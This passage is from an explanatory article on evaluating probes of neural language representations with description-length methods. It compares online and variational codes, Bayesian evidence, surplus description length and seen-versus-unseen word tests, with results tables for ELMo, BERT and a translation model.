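This code uses only the fit to the training labels and makes no predictions on later blocks, but memorising random labels doesn't shorten it either, because storing them in the weights takes, on average, at least as many bits as it saves on the labels.

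The method Voita and Titov chose also removes units the probe doesn't need. Their probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On ELMo's first layer, the input and the two hidden layers shrank to 664, 55 and 35 units for part-of-speech tags, and to 824, 272 and 260 units for a control task.

### Word lists compress too

That control task was Hewitt and Liang's, which gives each word type one random tag. A word has the same tag every time it appears, so a probe that memorises words can predict their tags in later blocks. These are the results for a probe with two hidden layers and 950,028 training tokens, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

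| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real | Online code: control | Variational code: real | Variational code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

The uniform code would take about 5.1 million bits, so the online code compresses even the control labels by a factor of 7 to 17. A probe can shorten the description length by memorising words, but not by memorising single tokens.

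On the word embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real tags, though the control labels take far more bits. Both results are what one would expect from a probe that works like a word list, although Voita and Titov conclude that description length is right here and accuracy is wrong. Each word has only one control tag, so a complete list makes few mistakes on the control task, while real tags depend on context. Completing the list takes many bits because nothing predicts a word's random tag before its first appearance. If a text has 40,000 word types and each random tag carries four bits, encoding the tags at those first appearances alone takes 160,000 bits.

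Both codes rank the layers in the same order, which differs from the order by selectivity. The real tags have a shorter description on the first layer, but Hewitt and Liang's probes were more selective on the second. Subtracting the real code's length from the control code's would also favour the second layer, by 602 to 419 with the online code, because the control code is so much longer there. The choice between the rankings depends on whether a representation should score lower for making words easy to recognise.

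Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe sizes. On the embeddings, accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of the ten sizes, but the real tags always had the shorter code. Voita and Titov call description length stable across settings. The rankings were stable, and so was the real tags' online code, which stayed between 163 and 173, but the control labels' online code ranged from 275 to 438. Accuracy on the real tags was also stable, between 93.5% and 93.7%.

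A stronger argument for description length is that it separates layers with similar accuracies. The first layer had the higher accuracy with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%), but the second had the higher accuracy with another (97.48% against 97.38%). Over five seeds, the code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart.

The gap between a trained and an untrained network is also larger in online code length than in accuracy. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones and probed for constituents, which are phrases such as noun phrases. Accuracy was 86.4% for the trained first layer, 77.6% for the random one and 75.9% for the embeddings alone. The online codes were 570 thousand bits long for the trained layer, 1,081 thousand for the random one and 1,149 thousand for the embeddings, so by that measure the random layer was hardly better than the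 embeddings.

### Evidence without a held-out set

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score a representation and a probe together by their Bayesian evidence. The evidence is the probability that the probe gives to all the training labels on average over its possible weights, before any training:

$$p(y_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n}) = \int p(y_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n},\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

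The calculation needs no held-out examples, so the evidence may look like a measure of training fit. The chain rule of probability gives another way to write it:

$$\log p(y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1}),$$

where every term also depends on the representations. Each term is a prediction of one label from the labels before it. The evidence is therefore a sum of *n* predictions on labels not yet seen, even though every label comes from the training set. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, it is the length of an online code whose blocks contain one example each and whose probe learns by Bayes' rule. The total is the same in whatever order the examples come, which isn't true of an online code with an ordinarily trained network. The variational code is always at least as long as this ideal one, and the excess measures how far β is from the exact posterior distribution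 over the weights.

Suppose a probe is a table with one entry for each distinct vector, there are two classes, and every table is equally likely under the prior. After training on 100 distinct vectors, the table reproduces any labels without error. Its evidence is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whether the labels are true or random, the same as guessing each label by coin toss. If the 100 examples are instead five vectors that occur 20 times each, and each vector always has the same label, the evidence rises to 2⁻⁵. Memorising raises the score in this case because the first label seen for each vector predicts its other 19, which makes 95 predicted labels in total.

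The prior determines how much a rule reduces the number of bits needed to encode the labels. Suppose the probe can also use one simple rule that fits all 100 labels. If the prior gives the rule a probability of one half, the labels take 1 bit. If it gives the rule 2⁻²⁰, they take 20 bits. At 2⁻²⁰⁰ they take about 100 bits, as they would without the rule. For an ordinary probe, weight decay corresponds to a bell-shaped prior around zero, and too wide a prior lowers the evidence by spreading probability over weights that fit badly.

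For each representation, Immer and colleagues therefore choose the number of layers and the strength of weight decay that give the highest evidence. The chosen prior depends on all the labels, so the terms in the chain rule are no longer predictions from earlier labels only. This matters little when there is one strength for each group of weights. It could matter more in their experiment with a linear probe where every weight has its own strength, because there are thousands of strengths to tune. They also approximate the integral, so their scores are estimates of the evidence.

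Immer and colleagues found that random vectors never had higher evidence than vectors from a trained network in 28 tasks. They drew a new random vector for every token, which left a probe nothing to learn from, so this is a weaker test than Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders. A separate baseline with a fixed random vector per word did better, as expected. FastText beat multilingual BERT on tense and on every word-level task in Turkish, while BERT was better on grammatical relations in all six languages.

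They did hold out some words to check the scores. With BERT and German tags, weakening the weight decay on a linear probe widened the gap between training and test loss and lowered the evidence. The evidence therefore reflected the overfitting, even though it was computed from the training words alone.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on a larger scale, using image networks. It subtracts a network's final loss on its training labels from the length of the labels' online code. In the example with 800 random labels, this difference is about 2,510 bits for a probe that ends up fitting them all with confidence. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, although it uses only training data. The measure failed, giving negative values, for three CIFAR-100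 networks that had barely learned their training labels.

### Why the amount of data changes the ranking

Both description length and held-out accuracy depend on how many examples the researcher has. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new data against the size of its training set. The usual held-out score is one point on this curve, and the online description length is approximately the area under the curve up to that point.

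Two curves can cross, as in an example from Whitney and colleagues. Each input is a string of *d* bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1. One representation is the true label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw string.

If the errors affect 10% of labels, a probe on the first representation is right 90% of the time from the start and never improves. If *d* is 100, a probe on the raw string can only guess until it has seen about 100 examples, after which it can solve for the secret positions and is always right. Held-out accuracy is therefore higher with the first representation until about 100 examples, and higher with the raw string after that. Description length switches later, at about 213 examples, because encoding the labels takes 0.47 bits per label with the first representation and 100 bits in total with the raw string.

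The same thing happened when Whitney and colleagues probed ELMo for part-of-speech tags. Losses and code lengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| ELMo layer | 461 tokens: loss | 461 tokens: code length | 474,838 tokens: loss | 474,838 tokens: code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| First | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 |
| Second | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

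The embeddings have the shortest code with 461 tokens, but the first layer has the shortest with 474,838. Simple word information can be learned from few examples, while the advantage of context appears only with more. Any claim that one layer is better than another needs to include the number of training examples.

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε instead. One measure is the smallest training set with which the probe reaches the target. The other, surplus description length, is the area between the curve and the target:

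$$\text{surplus} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where *L*(*i*) is the expected loss after training on *i* examples. For a target of 0.1, the first ELMo layer needed about 238,000 tokens and the second about 475,000. The embeddings didn't reach it with all the data, so the method gives only a lower bound for them.

Once the probes have reached the target, more data no longer changes the ranking, but choosing a different target can. In the example with secret positions, the noisy label reaches a target of 0.5 bits immediately but can never reach 0.3 bits. A researcher still has to justify the target, though it may be easier to say what loss would be useful than how many examples to use.

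In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) replace the target with the final model's loss on test data. They developed the measure to study what fine-tuning teaches a language model, and argue that random labels give an expected value of zero however much the model memorises. This holds if the final model's predictions on new data are no worse than guessing. The overconfident probe in the 800-label example has a test loss of 3.3 bits per label, so its excess is 2,510 − (800 × 3.3) = −130 bits.

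### Words the probe has seen and words it hasn't

Since memorised words shorten the code, description length can't show how much of a probe's success depends on them. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* estimates this from the true labels. Comparing test words that occurred in training with words that didn't would be misleading, because the new ones are mostly rare. The paper makes the two groups comparable by chance:

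1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves and train the probe on one half only.
2. Call a word "seen" if it occurs only in that half, and "unseen" if it occurs only in the other.
3. Compare the probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words in the test set, ignoring all other words.
4. Repeat with new splits and combine the results.

The case study probed a Czech-to-English translation model for parts of speech, with ten splits for each setting. The table gives accuracy on seen words minus accuracy on unseen words, in percentage points.

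| Training sentences | Word embeddings, linear | Word embeddings, multilayer | Contextual vectors, linear | Contextual vectors, multilayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 14.2 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 30,000 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

With contextual vectors and plenty of data, the linear probe did equally well on words absent from its training data. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe could learn random labels for much of ELMo's vocabulary. A probe that can memorise words therefore may not gain much from doing so, although the two experiments used different networks.

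The paper concludes that the stronger probe memorises more, but its figures support this only for contextual vectors. On word embeddings, the multilayer probe had the smaller gap at every size because it was better than the linear probe on unseen words. The linear probe also got worse on seen words as the data grew, from 98.5% with 50 sentences to 93.5% with 30,000, probably because it had too little capacity to memorise a larger vocabulary.

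The method applies mostly to uncommon words. A test-set word that occurs in one training sentence has a 50% chance of ending up in the unseen group. For a word that occurs in ten, the chance is about one in a thousand, so a gap of zero is no evidence about common words such as "the" or "run".

### Counting bits across different probes

The variational code adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe to the number needed to encode the labels. Cao and colleagues keep the probe's size separate by plotting accuracy against the number of bits in its parameters. Recording a parameter between *a* and *b* with precision δ takes log₂((*b* − *a*)/δ) bits, so a weight between −1 and 1 takes 8 bits at a precision of 1/128.

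The 72-bit version of their subnetwork probe has one on-off switch for each of BERT's weight matrices. They also tested finer versions with one switch for each neuron (about 55,000 bits) or each weight (42 million bits). The multilayer probe has from about 1,500 to 1.2 million parameters, depending on the rank of its hidden layer. Its accuracy in tagging and parsing dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits, where the subnetwork probe still did well.

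Adding the bits needed to describe the probe to the bits needed to encode the labels would set the trade-off between them. With 200,000 tokens to label, an extra 20,000 bits of probe are worthwhile only if they save more than 0.1 bits per label. With the plot, readers have to choose the trade-off themselves. The plot also counts every parameter in full, while the variational code uses almost no bits for unimportant ones.

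A bit count also limits how much a probe can memorise. A probe described by *P* bits can be one of at most 2ᴾ classifiers, so by Massart's lemma its expected training accuracy on *N* random binary labels is at most

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{P\ln 2}{2N}} .$$

With 200,000 labels, a probe can reach a training accuracy of at most 51% by memorisation if it has 72 bits, and at most 69% if it has 20,000. The 51% limit, which is for Cao and colleagues' probe, does not account for the classification layer. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses a similar bound to argue that high training accuracy on a large dataset must come from information already in the model.

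Cao and colleagues also tested both probes on a BERT with all its weights reset, this time with one switch per neuron. In recognising names of people, places and organisations, the subnetwork probe scored 87.9 on the trained BERT and 30.8 on the reset one, while the multilayer probe scored 84.8 and 53.3. In tagging, however, the subnetwork probe did slightly better than the multilayer probe on the reset network, at 71.5% against 69.2%, so its small description doesn't make it worse at learning every task without help from trained weights.

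### Costs and current use

| Measure | What it takes to run |
|---|---|
| Online description length | Ten ordinary probes on growing subsets, with Voita and Titov's blocks |
| Variational description length | One Bayesian probe with a different loss, trained for about 200 passes |
| Bayesian evidence | 500 passes for each architecture, with repeated estimates of the integral |
| Loss against training-set size | Several probes at each size: about two minutes on one GPU for a small task, an hour for ELMo tagging |
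| Seen and unseen words | Ten probes, each trained on half the sentences |
| Bits in the parameters | No extra training for one probe, but a full curve needs a probe of each size |

The online code requires training several probes, but the total computation is similar to that of one ordinary run if each probe makes the same number of passes over its data. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, so the ten training sets together contain about as many examples as the full dataset. If the training procedure uses development data to decide when to stop, the receiver needs those labels too, and the score no longer comes from the training set alone.

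Pagani and colleagues reduced the computation further by updating a single probe as new batches arrived and mixing in older examples, instead of training a new probe for each block. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also use description-length probes, though their nearly identical descriptions suggest that they report the same experiment. Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length is now used mainly in the version that Donoway and colleagues adapted for fine-tuning. Recent probing studies that use Bayesian evidence or compare seen and unseen words are harder to find.
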